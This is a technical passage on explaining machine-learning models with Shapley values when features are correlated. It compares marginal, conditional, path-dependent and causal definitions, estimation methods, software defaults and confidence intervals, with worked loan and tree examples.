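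Mougan and colleagues also checked whether the choice between marginal and conditional values affects this test. They used four prediction tasks based on US census data and compared people recorded as White with those recorded as "Other". Both the predictor and the inspector were linear models. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2026 doctoral thesis by one of the co-authors, reprints the results.

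| Task | AUC with marginal values | AUC with conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.736438 | 0.736439 |
| Employment | 0.747923 | 0.747923 |
| Residential mobility | 0.690734 | 0.690735 |
| Travel time | 0.790512 | 0.790512 |

These negligible differences do not show that the two kinds of value are interchangeable in fairness audits. In a linear model, both are linear functions of the same features, at least when the conditional values are calculated from means and covariances. A linear inspector can therefore usually produce the same ranking of people from either set of attributions, even if the attributions are very different. In the lending example, the two methods differed on whether group mattered at all in the neighbourhood model, and this kind of test would not have revealed that difference.

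The inspector's coefficients for the income task were also nearly identical, apart from one reversed sign that looks like a misprint. The argument about linear functions does not explain this, because different attributions would normally lead to different coefficients. The similarity suggests that the attributions were almost the same, which is surprising for features as closely related as marital status and household relationship. A more informative comparison would use nonlinear models, features with known correlations and more pairs of groups, and would report the attributions as well as the AUC.

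## Estimating conditional values from data

The conditional values in the loan, disease and neighbourhood examples came from counting matching cases in small tables. This is rarely possible with real datasets. A model with d features has 2^d coalitions, and all but the empty and full ones require an average over matching cases. Each prediction therefore needs 1,022 averages with 10 features, and about 268 million with the 28 features of the mortgage model that Aas and colleagues explained.

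One can sample the coalitions at random, but each sampled coalition still requires the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones. This distribution has to be estimated because it can't be read directly from the data.

### Exact matching

Sundararajan and Najmi take the features one at a time, deleting the rows that do not match the explained input on that feature and recording the average prediction after each deletion. Each step therefore searches only the rows that remain.

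The procedure fails for continuous features. Suppose a lender records incomes and debts to the cent, and no other borrower in the data shares any of the applicant's values. Whichever feature comes first, deleting the rows that don't match it leaves only the applicant's own row, so v jumps from the average prediction to the model's prediction for the applicant. The first feature gets the whole difference. Each feature comes first equally often, so all features get the same attribution, whatever the model. If the applicant isn't in the data, no rows remain and v is undefined.

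In the diabetes model from Sundararajan and Najmi, a tiny amount of noise in the data made all ten attributions equal, including those of the seven features that the model ignores. Accepting near matches helps, but the definition of conditional values does not specify how near they should be. The two widths that Sundararajan and Najmi tried, 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, gave different attributions.

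### Drawing the unknown features from an estimated distribution

Aas and colleagues replaced the cut-off with weights. For each coalition S, their distance-weighted method calculates how far each training row is from the explained input on the known features alone:

D² = (x_S − row_S)ᵀ C[S, S]⁻¹ (x_S − row_S) / |S|.

With one known feature, D is the difference between the row's value and the explained input's value, measured in standard deviations. Each row gets the weight exp(−D²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. If σ is 0.1, a row 0.1 standard deviations away has a weight of 0.61, and a row 0.3 away has a weight of 0.01. The method keeps the rows with the largest weights, enough to make up, say, 90 percent of the total weight. It then replaces their known features with those of the explained input, runs the model on each row and takes the weighted average of the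 outputs.

A small σ makes the estimate noisy because it relies on a few close rows, while a large σ biases it by including rows that do not match well. As σ grows without limit, all rows get equal weight and the method returns marginal values. Aas and colleagues chose σ with a statistical criterion that balances the two errors, but this takes a lot of computation, so they also tried fixing σ at 0.1. Neither choice was always better. The method worked very well when only a few features were known, but when more are known, hardly any row is close on all of them.

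Their Gaussian method avoids this problem by using every training row for every coalition. It estimates the means and covariances of all the features and assumes that they jointly follow a bell curve. The conditional means then come from the formula given earlier for linear models, and the conditional covariance matrix is

C[rest, rest] − C[rest, S] C[S, S]⁻¹ C[S, rest].

The Gaussian method draws many sets of unknown values from this distribution, runs the model on each and averages the outputs. It fails when the features are related in a way that covariances don't capture. Suppose x1 is distributed symmetrically around zero and x2 is its square. The two are uncorrelated, so the method draws x2 independently of x1 and returns marginal values, even though x1 determines x2.

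A Gaussian copula relaxes part of the assumption. It converts each value to its rank among the training rows and then to the corresponding point on a bell curve, applies the Gaussian method, and converts the results back. Skewed features such as income therefore keep their own distributions. The links between features must still follow the Gaussian pattern, so the copula also fails when x2 is the square of x1 or when features are closely linked only at extreme values. All three of these methods require categories such as occupation to be recoded as numbers first.

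Aas and colleagues got their best results for skewed data by combining two methods, using distance weights when up to three features were known and the Gaussian method when more were known. In a simulation with ten skewed features, the average distance between the attributions and the exact conditional values was 1.18 for marginal values, 0.53 for the copula, 0.38 for the Gaussian method, 0.31 for distance weights and 0.20 for the combination. The first number mostly reflects the gap between the marginal and conditional definitions. The others are estimation errors, and they were between a sixth and almost half the size of that gap.

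Generative models learn the distribution without assuming its shape. Frye and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses each row into a few hidden numbers, and the decoder turns these back into a row. They trained a second encoder to find suitable hidden numbers from the known features alone. To fill in the features missing from a coalition, we give this encoder the known features, draw hidden numbers from its output, decode them into complete rows, and run the explained model on those rows. One autoencoder works for all coalitions and can handle both numbers and categories. But it is trained to produce realistic rows, not accurate values of v, so it may model details that hardly affect the predictions.

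In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) also tested a simpler generative method. For each coalition, it grows a decision tree that uses the known features to sort the training rows into groups, then draws the unknown values from the group that the explained input falls into. Every coalition needs its own tree, and the researchers judged the method infeasible for census data with 14 features.

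### Predicting the model's output from the known features

All the methods so far estimate a whole distribution and then take an average over it, while regression estimates the average directly. We run the explained model on every training row, record its predictions, and fit a second model to predict them from the features in S. The second model's output for the explained input is the estimate of v(S).

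We can fit a separate regression for each coalition, or train a single one, often called a surrogate, on rows in which the unknown features are blanked out and extra columns mark which ones are missing. If we apply every coalition to each of 1,000 training rows, the surrogate's training table has 254,000 rows for 8 features and 65.5 million for 16. Frye and colleagues avoided building such a table by training a neural network on randomly chosen coalitions.

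Both kinds of regression must be refitted for each model explained, whereas samples of the unknown features can be reused across models. A regression can also be too simple to approximate v well, for example if it fits a straight line to a curve.

Tabular foundation models remove most of the work of fitting a separate regression for each coalition. The best known, TabPFN, is a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial tables. Given a table of cases with known outcomes and some cases without, it predicts the missing outcomes in one pass, with no further training. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* applies TabPFN to each coalition in turn, giving it only the coalition's columns and the predictions of the model being explained.

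The researchers also tried supplying the full table once and marking the unknown features as missing in the explained rows. This shortcut worked badly, probably because the artificial tables rarely had entire columns missing. Results were much better when the researchers also blanked out features in the solved cases, but usually still worse than with separate regressions.

### Measuring the error without knowing the right answer

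The exact value of v is unknown for real data, but it is still possible to compare estimates of it. Let c be any estimate of v(S), and write f(X) − c as the sum of f(X) − v(S) and v(S) − c. If we square this sum and average over the cases that match on S, the cross term disappears, because f(X) − v(S) averages to zero among those cases. This leaves

E[(f(X) − c)² | x_S] = E[(f(X) − v(S))² | x_S] + (v(S) − c)².

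The last term is the squared error of the estimate, so the left side is smallest when c equals v(S). The first term on the right remains even then, because the known features do not fully determine the prediction.

In the loan example, the three late payers have predictions of 60, 60 and 30. The conditional v is their mean, 50, and the average squared gap between it and the three predictions is 200. The marginal estimate of 40 has an average squared gap of 300. The extra 100 is the square of its error, which is 10.

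Frye and colleagues score an estimation method by averaging the squared gap between the actual prediction and the estimated v(S) over held-out cases and many coalitions. Part of the score comes from variation in the prediction that the features in S can't explain. This part is the same for every method, so the difference between two methods' scores is the difference in their mean squared error in estimating v(S).

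| Dataset | Marginal | Generative | Regression | Attainable minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

The researchers could calculate the minimum score for the drug survey because exact matching works there. The generative score is only 15 percent below the marginal one, but its excess over the minimum is about half as large, 0.0100 compared with 0.0198. The excess for regression is just 0.0005. Because these models predict probabilities, the typical error in v is about 14 percentage points for the marginal method, 10 for the generative method and 2 for regression. Regression was also more stable when the researchers repeated the training, and it needed about a tenth as many runs of the explained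 model.

Unless its minimum is known, the score can be used to rank methods but not to tell whether the best one is accurate. It also measures errors in v, which can cancel in the attributions. In the loan example, estimates of 60 and 70 for the two one-feature coalitions, instead of the correct 50 and 60, would still give attributions of 10 and 20. In their simulations, however, Olsen and colleagues found that methods with low scores usually gave accurate attributions too. The score also takes conditional values as the truth, as the 2019 experiments did, so a poor score for marginal values isn't evidence against them.

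### How the methods rank

Olsen and colleagues compared the main methods on simulated data with eight features and on real datasets. On simulated Gaussian data with correlated features, the Gaussian and copula methods were usually the most accurate, as expected. Separate regressions improved relative to the others as the correlation rose. When the data followed a skewed distribution instead, the Gaussian method did worse. A method that assumed the correct distribution was the most accurate, followed by an autoencoder.

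The table shows scores for four of the real datasets. The TabPFN scores come from the 2026 paper, which used the same data and explained the same models. Units differ between columns, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Abalone (7 features) | Diabetes (10) | Wine (11) | Census (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Type of model explained* | *smooth* | *linear* | *random forest* | *boosted trees* |
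| Marginal | 8.68 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Distance weights | 1.54 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Gaussian | 1.35 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.22 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Autoencoder | 1.18 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate smooth regressions | 1.17 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Separate random forests | 1.24 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Separate boosted trees | 1.19 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
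| Single neural network | 1.17 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| Separate TabPFN | 1.14 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

No method is always best, but regressions tend to do best when they resemble the explained model. Random forests were best at explaining a random forest, and smooth regressions did well on smooth models. TabPFN had the best scores for abalone and diabetes, although its lead on diabetes was negligible. The 2026 paper describes TabPFN as only slightly worse than tree-based regressions when the explained model is built from trees. That description fits the census data but not the wine data, where TabPFN improved on the marginal score by 0.016 and random forests improved on it by 0.074.

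In the census column, the single neural network scored worse than the marginal method, which does not estimate conditional distributions. Olsen and colleagues also tested the network design from Frye and colleagues, which scored 0.085, about twice the marginal score. In 2020, the same design had clearly beaten the marginal method on census data. The two studies explained different models, but Olsen and colleagues also used a smaller network, trained it for less time and did not tune it for this dataset. A method's accuracy is therefore hard to judge from its name without a score for the case at hand.

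### Choosing a method

With a few yes-or-no features and plenty of data, exact matching is simple and needs no assumptions. If the features are continuous and roughly bell-shaped, the Gaussian method is fast and other methods rarely do better, though the copula is safer when some features are skewed. Autoencoders and separate regressions are more suitable for a mix of numbers and categories.

Each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions, which limits what is practical. Separate regressions for the 14 census features took 35 days of processor time with boosted trees. TabPFN took about 11 hours on a graphics processor. Averaging eight passes increased that to three days and made almost no difference to the score. With many more features, the realistic options are to use a single surrogate or autoencoder, sample the coalitions, or treat groups of features as single players. Olsen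 and colleagues also expect accuracy to fall as the number of features grows, but did not test this.

The choice of method also depends on how many predictions need explaining. To explain 250 predictions of a model with eight features, the Gaussian method ran the model almost 16 million times and took 37 minutes. A set of smooth regressions took under two minutes to train and then explained all 250 in about half a second. A bank that must explain every decision immediately would prefer regression. A researcher comparing several models on the same data might prefer to draw samples once and reuse them for each model.

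### Confidence intervals for conditional importance

Most of these methods don't indicate how uncertain their estimates are. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) derives confidence intervals for a global measure, which describes a feature's importance over a whole dataset. The measure uses the remainder from the error criterion. This remainder is the average squared gap between the prediction and the exact conditional v, and a feature's importance is the average amount by which learning its value reduces it.

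For the six past borrowers, the remainder is 500 if nothing is known, 100 if only the late payment is known, 50 if only the debt is known, and 0 if both are known. Learning about the late payment reduces the remainder by 400 if it comes first and by 50 if it comes second, so its importance is the average, 225. The same calculation gives the debt an importance of 275.

To estimate this from data, Gnasso divides the cases into three parts and fits a Gaussian copula to two of them at a time to explain the third. Squaring a single estimate of the gap would give too large a value on average, because random error in the estimate of v adds to the square. Gnasso therefore estimates v twice from separate draws and multiplies the two gaps. The average of these products over all cases is the importance, and their variation between cases gives a standard error.

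A 95 percent interval should contain the true value in 95 percent of repetitions. With 500 cases and independent features, the actual share, called coverage, was 91 to 96 percent. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, their coverage fell to 73 and 68 percent. In a further simulation at the same correlation, more data lowered coverage for the first feature, from 76 percent with 500 cases to 46 percent with 2,000.

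Gnasso attributes this to the near-duplication of the features and recommends reporting their importance as a group. A simpler cause seems to be the random sampling of feature orders. The method samples 30 orders, and the published formula appears to use the same ones for every case. In the simulated model, the first feature contributes 8.41 if it comes before the feature it is correlated with, and 0.76 if it comes after. If each third of the data has its own 30 orders, chance variation in which of the two comes first adds a standard deviation of about 0.40, however many cases there are. Combining this with the reported standard errors gives predicted spreads of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43 for 500, 1,000 and 2,000 cases, close to the observed spreads of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.46.

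If this is right, the remedy is to sample more orders, or new ones for each case. Gnasso tested more orders and saw no benefit, but only with independent features, for which the order makes no difference in that model.

The intervals also depend on the copula being suitable. When Gnasso simulated two features linked mainly at low values, the Gaussian copula underestimated one feature's importance and overestimated the other's, and coverage fell to 80 and 88 percent.

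Even when the interval is valid, a feature that the model does not use can have a significant conditional value. In another simulation, one such feature had a correlation of 0.8 with a feature the model did use. The conditional test found the unused feature significant in all 60 repetitions, while a marginal version of the test did so in 5 percent of them. Both results are correct for the quantity each test estimates. When features are correlated, almost every feature carries some information about the prediction, so conditional significance means little. In Gnasso's applications to concrete strength and Californian house prices, all eight features were significant in each case.

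### When estimation error looks like a finding

Two opposite errors both give every feature an equal share of the credit once it is averaged over all orders. If matching is too strict, the first feature in each order gets all the credit, and if a regression returns the average prediction for every coalition, the last feature does. The equal shares can be mistaken for a real finding, because exact conditional values do divide credit equally among copies of a feature.

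Estimation error can also hide the difference between the two definitions. In the earlier product model, f = x1 × x2 with a correlation of 0.8, the average output among cases with a given x1 is 0.8 x1², a U-shaped curve. The best straight line through it is flat, at the overall average of 0.8. At the input (2, 1), a linear regression therefore gives each feature an estimated conditional value of 0.6. The marginal values are also 0.6 each, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the two definitions agree at this input. The exact conditional values are 1.8 for x1 and −0.6 for x2.

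For one customer in the mortgage data, Aas and colleagues found that the group of features that raised the predicted risk of default most under their combined method lowered it most under the marginal method. They took this as a sign that the marginal explanation was wrong. But nobody knows the exact conditional values for these data, so the reversal could reflect the difference between the two definitions, estimation error or both.

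Estimation error is most serious in audits, where it can look like evidence of a proxy for a protected attribute. An auditor can check for this by shuffling the attribute's column and repeating the estimate several times. A shuffled column carries no information, so its exact conditional value is zero, and the estimates show how large a value error alone can produce.

This check does not detect the opposite error, in which an estimator misses a real proxy because it is too close to the marginal method. The auditor can look for that error by comparing scores on held-out cases. Frye and colleagues used their generative method in the census experiment with two networks, one of which they had trained to ignore sex. On those data, the method closed less than half of the gap between the marginal score and the regression score, so the sizes of the conditional values for sex are uncertain.

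## What the software computes, and the special case of tree models

Most people who use Shapley values get them from a software package, and many never choose a value function, so the default settings determine which values they get. SHAP returns marginal values for most types of model. For models made of decision trees, it often returns a third quantity that fits neither the marginal nor the conditional definition.

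### What each package returns

SHAP has separate explainers for different types of model. The kernel explainer works with any model and returns marginal values. The linear explainer does too, unless the user chooses the Impute option, which fills in the unknown features from the known ones and returns conditional values. SHAP's documentation calls the default "true to the model" and the Impute option "true to the data". SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation* explains that the conditional version assumes the features are jointly Gaussian.

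The tree explainer covers random forests and boosted trees. According to SHAP's documentation, it returns marginal values if the user supplies background data. Otherwise it uses a path-dependent algorithm, which relies on the number of training cases that reached each part of a tree. Choosing the method this way has been the documented default since version 0.47 (March 2025), and the notes for a 0.53 release candidate list no change to it. Gnasso describes recent releases as marginal by default, but this is true only for users who supply background data. "TreeSHAP values" reported without further detail could therefore be either marginal or path-dependent.

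*shapr* (2025) describes the Norwegian group's R and Python package, which focuses on conditional values. Its main function has no default estimation method, so the user has to pick one (Norsk Regnesentral, *Package 'shapr'*). One of the available methods, "independence", gives marginal values (Norsk Regnesentral, *understanding shapr*). The table also includes shapiq, a Python library, and kernelshap, an R package from ModelOriented.

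| Tool | Default result | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, kernel explainer | Marginal | – |
| SHAP, linear explainer | Marginal | Conditional, with Impute |
| SHAP, tree explainer | Marginal with background data, path-dependent without | The user can request either |
| shapiq, tree explainer | Path-dependent | Marginal, in "interventional" mode |
| kernelshap | Marginal | – |
| shapr | Conditional, by a method the user must choose | Marginal, with "independence" |

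### How background data change the answer

The kernel explainer calculates v for each coalition by overwriting background rows, as in the loan example, and then fits a weighted regression to get the attributions. The SHAP documentation suggests using the whole training set as background for small problems, and a single reference case or a few cluster centres for larger ones.

These choices can matter as much as the choice of value function. The table shows the loan applicant's marginal values, computed with four backgrounds. The model is the lender's original one, which predicts 60 for this applicant.

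| Background | Average prediction | Late payment | Debt in collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six past borrowers | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| One row of feature averages | 26.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Borrowers with neither problem (D, E, F) | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Late payers (A, B, C) | 50 | 0 | 10 |

The row of averages describes a borrower with half a late payment and a third of a debt. It gives the same attributions as drawing each feature separately, because it contains no information about which values occur together. The other three rows are all correct, but each compares the applicant with a different group.

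A user can make the last comparison by accident. If the user supplies no background data, ModelOriented's kernelshap package samples rows from the cases being explained, provided there are enough of them. A lender who asked for explanations of late payers only would then be comparing them with one another, and late payment would get a Shapley value of zero.

Attributions are more precise with more background rows. With all six borrowers as background, the late payment's attribution of 15 is the average of comparisons worth 0 for half the borrowers and 30 for the other half. If we drew rows at random from a large population with the same proportions, the standard error would be 1.5 points with 100 rows and about 0.5 with 1,000. This error isn't visible in the output, because the attributions still add up to the prediction minus the average over the chosen rows. Averaging over many explained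 cases doesn't cancel it out either, because they all share the same background. In a linear model, an error in a feature's background mean shifts everyone's attribution for that feature by the same amount.

SHAP's recommended background size for the tree explainer is 100 to 1,000 rows. But Independent, its standard routine for marginal background data, keeps only 100 rows unless the user raises the limit. Someone who supplies 50,000 rows can therefore get attributions based on 100 of them. Since May 2026 the software has logged a message when it drops rows, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), but Python hides messages at this level by default.

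Another default of the kernel explainer is more troublesome for audits. Since version 0.47, its regression has kept only the ten features it selects as most important. In a model with 30 features, at least 20 therefore get an attribution of exactly zero, even if the model uses them, and their share goes to the other features because the total is fixed. An auditor could mistake such a zero for evidence that the model ignores a protected attribute, but can avoid this by raising the limit to the number of features in the model.

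### The path-dependent algorithm on a small tree

Suppose the lender trains a decision tree on the six past borrowers. The tree splits first on late payments. The three borrowers without a late payment (D, E and F) reach a leaf, or end point, that predicts 10. The other three are split again on debts in collections, with C reaching a leaf that predicts 30 and A and B reaching one that predicts 60. The tree makes the same predictions as the lender's earlier model for all six borrowers, but it predicts 10 instead of 20 for a borrower with a debt in collections and no late payment.

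The path-dependent algorithm starts at the top. If a split uses a known feature, the algorithm follows the applicant's branch. If the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by the number of training cases in each. For the applicant with both problems, this gives four values:

- Neither feature known: half of the weight goes to the leaf that predicts 10. The other half goes to the second split, which averages (30 + 60 + 60)/3 = 50. So v = 30.
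- Late payment known: the algorithm follows the "yes" branch to the second split, so v = 50.
- Debt known: half of the weight goes to the leaf that predicts 10. The other half reaches the second split, where the applicant's debt leads to 60. So v = 35.
- Both known: v = 60.

The two values for a single known feature lead to the following attributions, shown with the marginal and conditional results for the same tree.

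| | v(late known) | v(debt known) | Late payment | Debt in collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | 50 | 35 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| Marginal | 40 | 35 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Conditional | 50 | 60 | 10 | 20 |

The path-dependent v equals the conditional one when only the late payment is known, because the counts at the second split cover only late payers. It equals the marginal one when only the debt is known, because the algorithm still gives equal weight to both branches of the top split, even though both borrowers who have a debt also paid late. Knowing a feature affects the weights below its split but not those above it. The resulting attributions can fall outside the range between the marginal and conditional values. Here the late payment gets 22.5, which is more than under either definition.

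Khashayar Filom and colleagues at Discover Financial Services note in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* that the algorithm was meant to estimate conditional values. More training data would not correct its estimates. With a million borrowers in the same proportions, v would still be 35 when only the debt is known. If the features are independent, the path-dependent, marginal and conditional values all agree.

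Path-dependent values also can't reveal a proxy that the model leaves out, because a feature that no tree splits on always gets zero. They also violate the model dummy axiom, because they can give a nonzero value to a feature that doesn't affect the predictions. Suppose a tree splits on neighbourhood first, and both branches then split on income in the same way and lead to the same outputs, so the predictions don't depend on neighbourhood. If incomes differ between neighbourhoods, the training counts in the two branches differ too, and knowing the neighbourhood changes v.

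### The marginal algorithm on the same tree

The marginal tree algorithm uses background rows instead of training counts. It sends the applicant's row and one background row down the tree together, following a single branch wherever both rows would take it. When the rows would take different branches, the choice depends on whether the feature is known, so the algorithm follows both branches and records which features must be known to reach each leaf.

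The applicant and borrower D take different branches at the first split. If the late payment is unknown, D's branch leads to 10. If it is known, they take different branches again at the second split, where the result is 60 if the debt is known and 30 if it is not. The late payment adds 20 if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, for an average of 35, and the debt gets 15. The same holds for E and F. As with the lender's earlier model, the debt gets all 30 points when the background row is C, and both features get 0 when it is A or B. Averaged over the six borrowers, the late payment gets 17.5 and the debt gets 12.5, as in the table.

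*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) gives the first complete proof that this procedure works. The algorithm visits each leaf at most once per background row, so it doesn't need a separate calculation for every coalition. Its running time is proportional to the number of background rows; 1,000 rows therefore take ten times as long as 100.

The counts stored in an ordinary tree can't replace the background data in the marginal calculation. When only the late payment is known, that calculation needs the share of all borrowers who have a debt, a third. The tree records only the share among late payers, two thirds, because it never splits the other borrowers by debt.

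Symmetric trees, which the CatBoost software builds, avoid this difficulty. Every node on the same level splits on the same feature at the same threshold, so there is a leaf for every combination of split outcomes, and the number of training examples in each leaf shows how common that combination is. Filom and colleagues used this to calculate marginal values for every leaf in advance, so explaining a prediction only requires looking them up. The precision depends on the size of the whole training set, which is usually far larger than a background sample.

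### Two trees that compute the same function

Path-dependent values can also differ between two trees that compute the same function. In an example from Filom and colleagues, two features range from −1 to 1. The table gives the model's output and the share of cases for each combination of signs.

| | x1 negative | x1 positive |
|---|---|---|
| x2 positive | 1 (27%) | 2 (39%) |
| x2 negative | 2.03 (33%) | 2.03 (1%) |

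One tree splits on x2 first and uses x1 only if x2 is positive. The other splits on x1 first and then on x2 in both branches. Both trees have an average prediction of 1.74, and both predict 1 when x1 is negative and x2 is positive. The values for this case are below. For the conditional row, I assume that only the signs of the features carry information about each other.

| | v(x1 known) | v(x2 known) | Value of x1 | Value of x2 |
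|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, x2 split first | 1.350 | 1.591 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, x1 split first | 1.567 | 1.400 | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal | 1.350 | 1.400 | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional | 1.567 | 1.591 | −0.382 | −0.358 |

x1 gets about twice as much credit for the low output as x2 when x2 is at the top of the tree, but x2 gets more when x1 is at the top. A lender who gave applicants the most important feature as the reason for a low score would name a different reason depending on the order of the splits. This affects 27 percent of cases. Neither the marginal nor the conditional values change with the order of the splits, because they depend only on the function and the data.

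A training algorithm could easily produce either tree. Such algorithms choose the split that leaves the least variance in the outcome. The two candidates for the top split leave 0.160 and 0.158, so a slightly different training sample could reverse the choice.

The problem may be smaller in models that combine many trees. If a model averaged the outputs of these two trees, its path-dependent values would be −0.389 and −0.352, close to both the marginal and the conditional values. Frye and colleagues also compared path-dependent values with the alternatives and found that they roughly tracked the marginal ones. This counts against using the algorithm for conditional values. It is not a strong reason to use it for marginal values either, because the same software calculates those exactly for any background data the user supplies.

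### Confidence intervals for marginal importance

To rank features over a whole dataset, people often average the absolute values of their attributions. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, derived confidence intervals for this average and for the average of the squared attributions. They use the marginal value function, but they don't apply it to a fitted model. Their target is what the attributions would be if the model were the true average outcome for each combination of features,

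μ(x) = E[Y | X = x].

Their intervals thus concern how the features relate to the outcome. They are not meant for an auditor who wants to know how precisely a feature's importance in one lender's model has been estimated.

Averaging the absolute marginal values of a fitted model carries the model's errors into the average. With flexible models, this bias can remain large compared with the sampling error even in large datasets. Whitehouse and colleagues add two corrections, based on pairs of cases in which one serves as the explained input and the other as background. The first corrects for errors in the estimated attributions, and the second uses the gap between actual and predicted outcomes to correct for errors in the model. Because the absolute value has a corner at zero, where the usual theory fails, they replace it with a smooth curve that approaches the absolute value as the sample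 grows.

The theory assumes that every altered row is a combination that can occur, because otherwise there are no outcomes from which to learn μ for that row. It also limits how much more common a combination may be among the altered rows than among real cases. The ratio of the two densities, raised to some power above two, must have a finite average over real cases. This second condition is quite restrictive for correlated features, although the researchers describe it as mild. For two jointly Gaussian features with correlation r, the average of the k-th power is finite only if |r| is less than 1/k, so the condition fails once |r| reaches 0.5. The intervals might still work beyond that point, but the proof does not cover them.

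### What a report should state

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use such methods. The checklist builds on five choices that define an attribution, including what it means for a feature to be absent and what the prediction is compared with. A report of Shapley values for correlated features should state at least the following.

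| Item | What to state | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | Marginal, conditional or path-dependent | Marginal |
| Background data | Source, selection, number of rows and average prediction | Six past borrowers, average 30 |
| Estimator | Algorithm, software version and settings, plus a held-out score for conditional values | Exact calculation over all coalitions |
| Feature list | Every feature that shares the credit, including copies, groups and features the model does not receive | Late payment, debt in collections |
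| Output | Probability, log-odds, score or decision | Chance of default in percent |

Naming the package is not enough to identify what was computed, because defaults change between versions. The explained output also needs to be stated, because the tree explainer does not always explain a probability. For a yes-or-no XGBoost model, it explains the log-odds by default, which is log(p/(1 − p)) for a predicted probability p. SHAP can explain probabilities directly only with the marginal algorithm, and Seldon's Alibi library likewise restricts its path-dependent algorithm to the raw output.

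Such a list helps specialists, but a loan applicant or a doctor may not know what follows from it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, want explanation providers to state this explicitly. One of their sample cards advises a rejected applicant to raise their savings to 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that this advice holds only if the applicant does not open a checking account, and that changing jobs could alter the decision.

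That card accompanies advice on how to change a decision, but Günther and colleagues also designed one for SHAP values in medical diagnosis. It shows several SHAP explanations so that readers can judge how stable they are, and it includes information about whether the attributions are connected to the prediction. They think this connection is possible only if the model has no strong interactions. The lender's original model has a strong interaction, because having both problems adds 20 points beyond their separate effects. A card for the applicant would therefore need a warning that clearing the debt would lower the predicted risk by 30 points, although the marginal method attributes only 15 points to the debt.

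## Adding knowledge of how the features cause one another

Clearing the debt would lower the applicant's predicted risk by 30 points if nothing else in the record changed. But changing one attribute of a person often changes others. For example, a late payment can cause a debt in collections, because the creditor may pass a long-unpaid bill to a debt collector. Marginal and conditional values do not depend on which feature affects which. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several kinds of Shapley value that do, but they require the user to supply the causal knowledge.

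### Two interventions with the same name

Intervening on a feature can mean changing the number given to the model, or changing the attribute in the world and letting that change affect other features. "Interventional" SHAP values are marginal values and involve only the first kind, as in the causal argument of Janzing and colleagues.

Tom Heskes and colleagues use the second kind in *Causal Shapley Values*. Their value function is

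v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

where the do-operator now sets the real attributes, so the unknown features respond as they would in the world. The result still explains the model's prediction. A related method, do-Shapley values, applies the same interventions to the actual outcome, as *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) points out.

Changing a model's input reveals a real cause only under strict conditions. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, give the example of a model that uses ice-cream sales to predict drownings. It may predict more drownings when someone raises the sales figure, although selling more ice cream does not cause drownings. They proved that changing an input has a nonzero average effect on the output exactly when the input is a direct cause of the outcome.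 The proof assumes that the model reproduces the true probabilities, that no relevant variable is missing (as the weather is from the ice-cream model), that no feature is an effect of the outcome, and that the statistical dependencies in the data match the causal structure.

### A model that uses temperature but not season

Heskes and colleagues illustrate causal values with bike rentals. Suppose a model receives the season, x1, and the temperature, x2, but uses only the temperature. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and each unit of x2 adds 1,000 rentals to the prediction. The season affects the temperature, but not the other way round.

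Two days have the same temperature, x2 = 0.5. One is in a warmer part of the year (x1 = 0.5), when the average temperature is 0.4, and the other is in a cooler part (x1 = −0.5), when the average is −0.4. The model predicts 500 rentals above average for each day.

On the warm-season day, setting the season raises the expected temperature to 0.4 and the expected prediction to 400 above average. The season therefore adds 400 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, because by then the temperature is already set. Its causal value is the average of the two, 200, and the temperature gets the other 300.

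| Values | Warm season: season | Warm season: temperature | Cool season: season | Cool season: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Conditional | 200 | 300 | −200 | 700 |
| Causal | 200 | 300 | −200 | 700 |

The marginal method gives the same explanation for both days. The causal method gives the temperature more credit on the cool-season day, which was mild for the time of year.

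Heskes and colleagues also split each added contribution into two parts. The direct effect is the change in the expected output when we enter the feature's value into the model but keep the distribution of the unknown features the same. The indirect effect is the further change when we let the feature's value alter that distribution. The season's 200 is entirely indirect because the model doesn't use the season, and the temperature's 300 is entirely direct. Marginal values contain only direct effects because they keep the distribution of the unknown features fixed.

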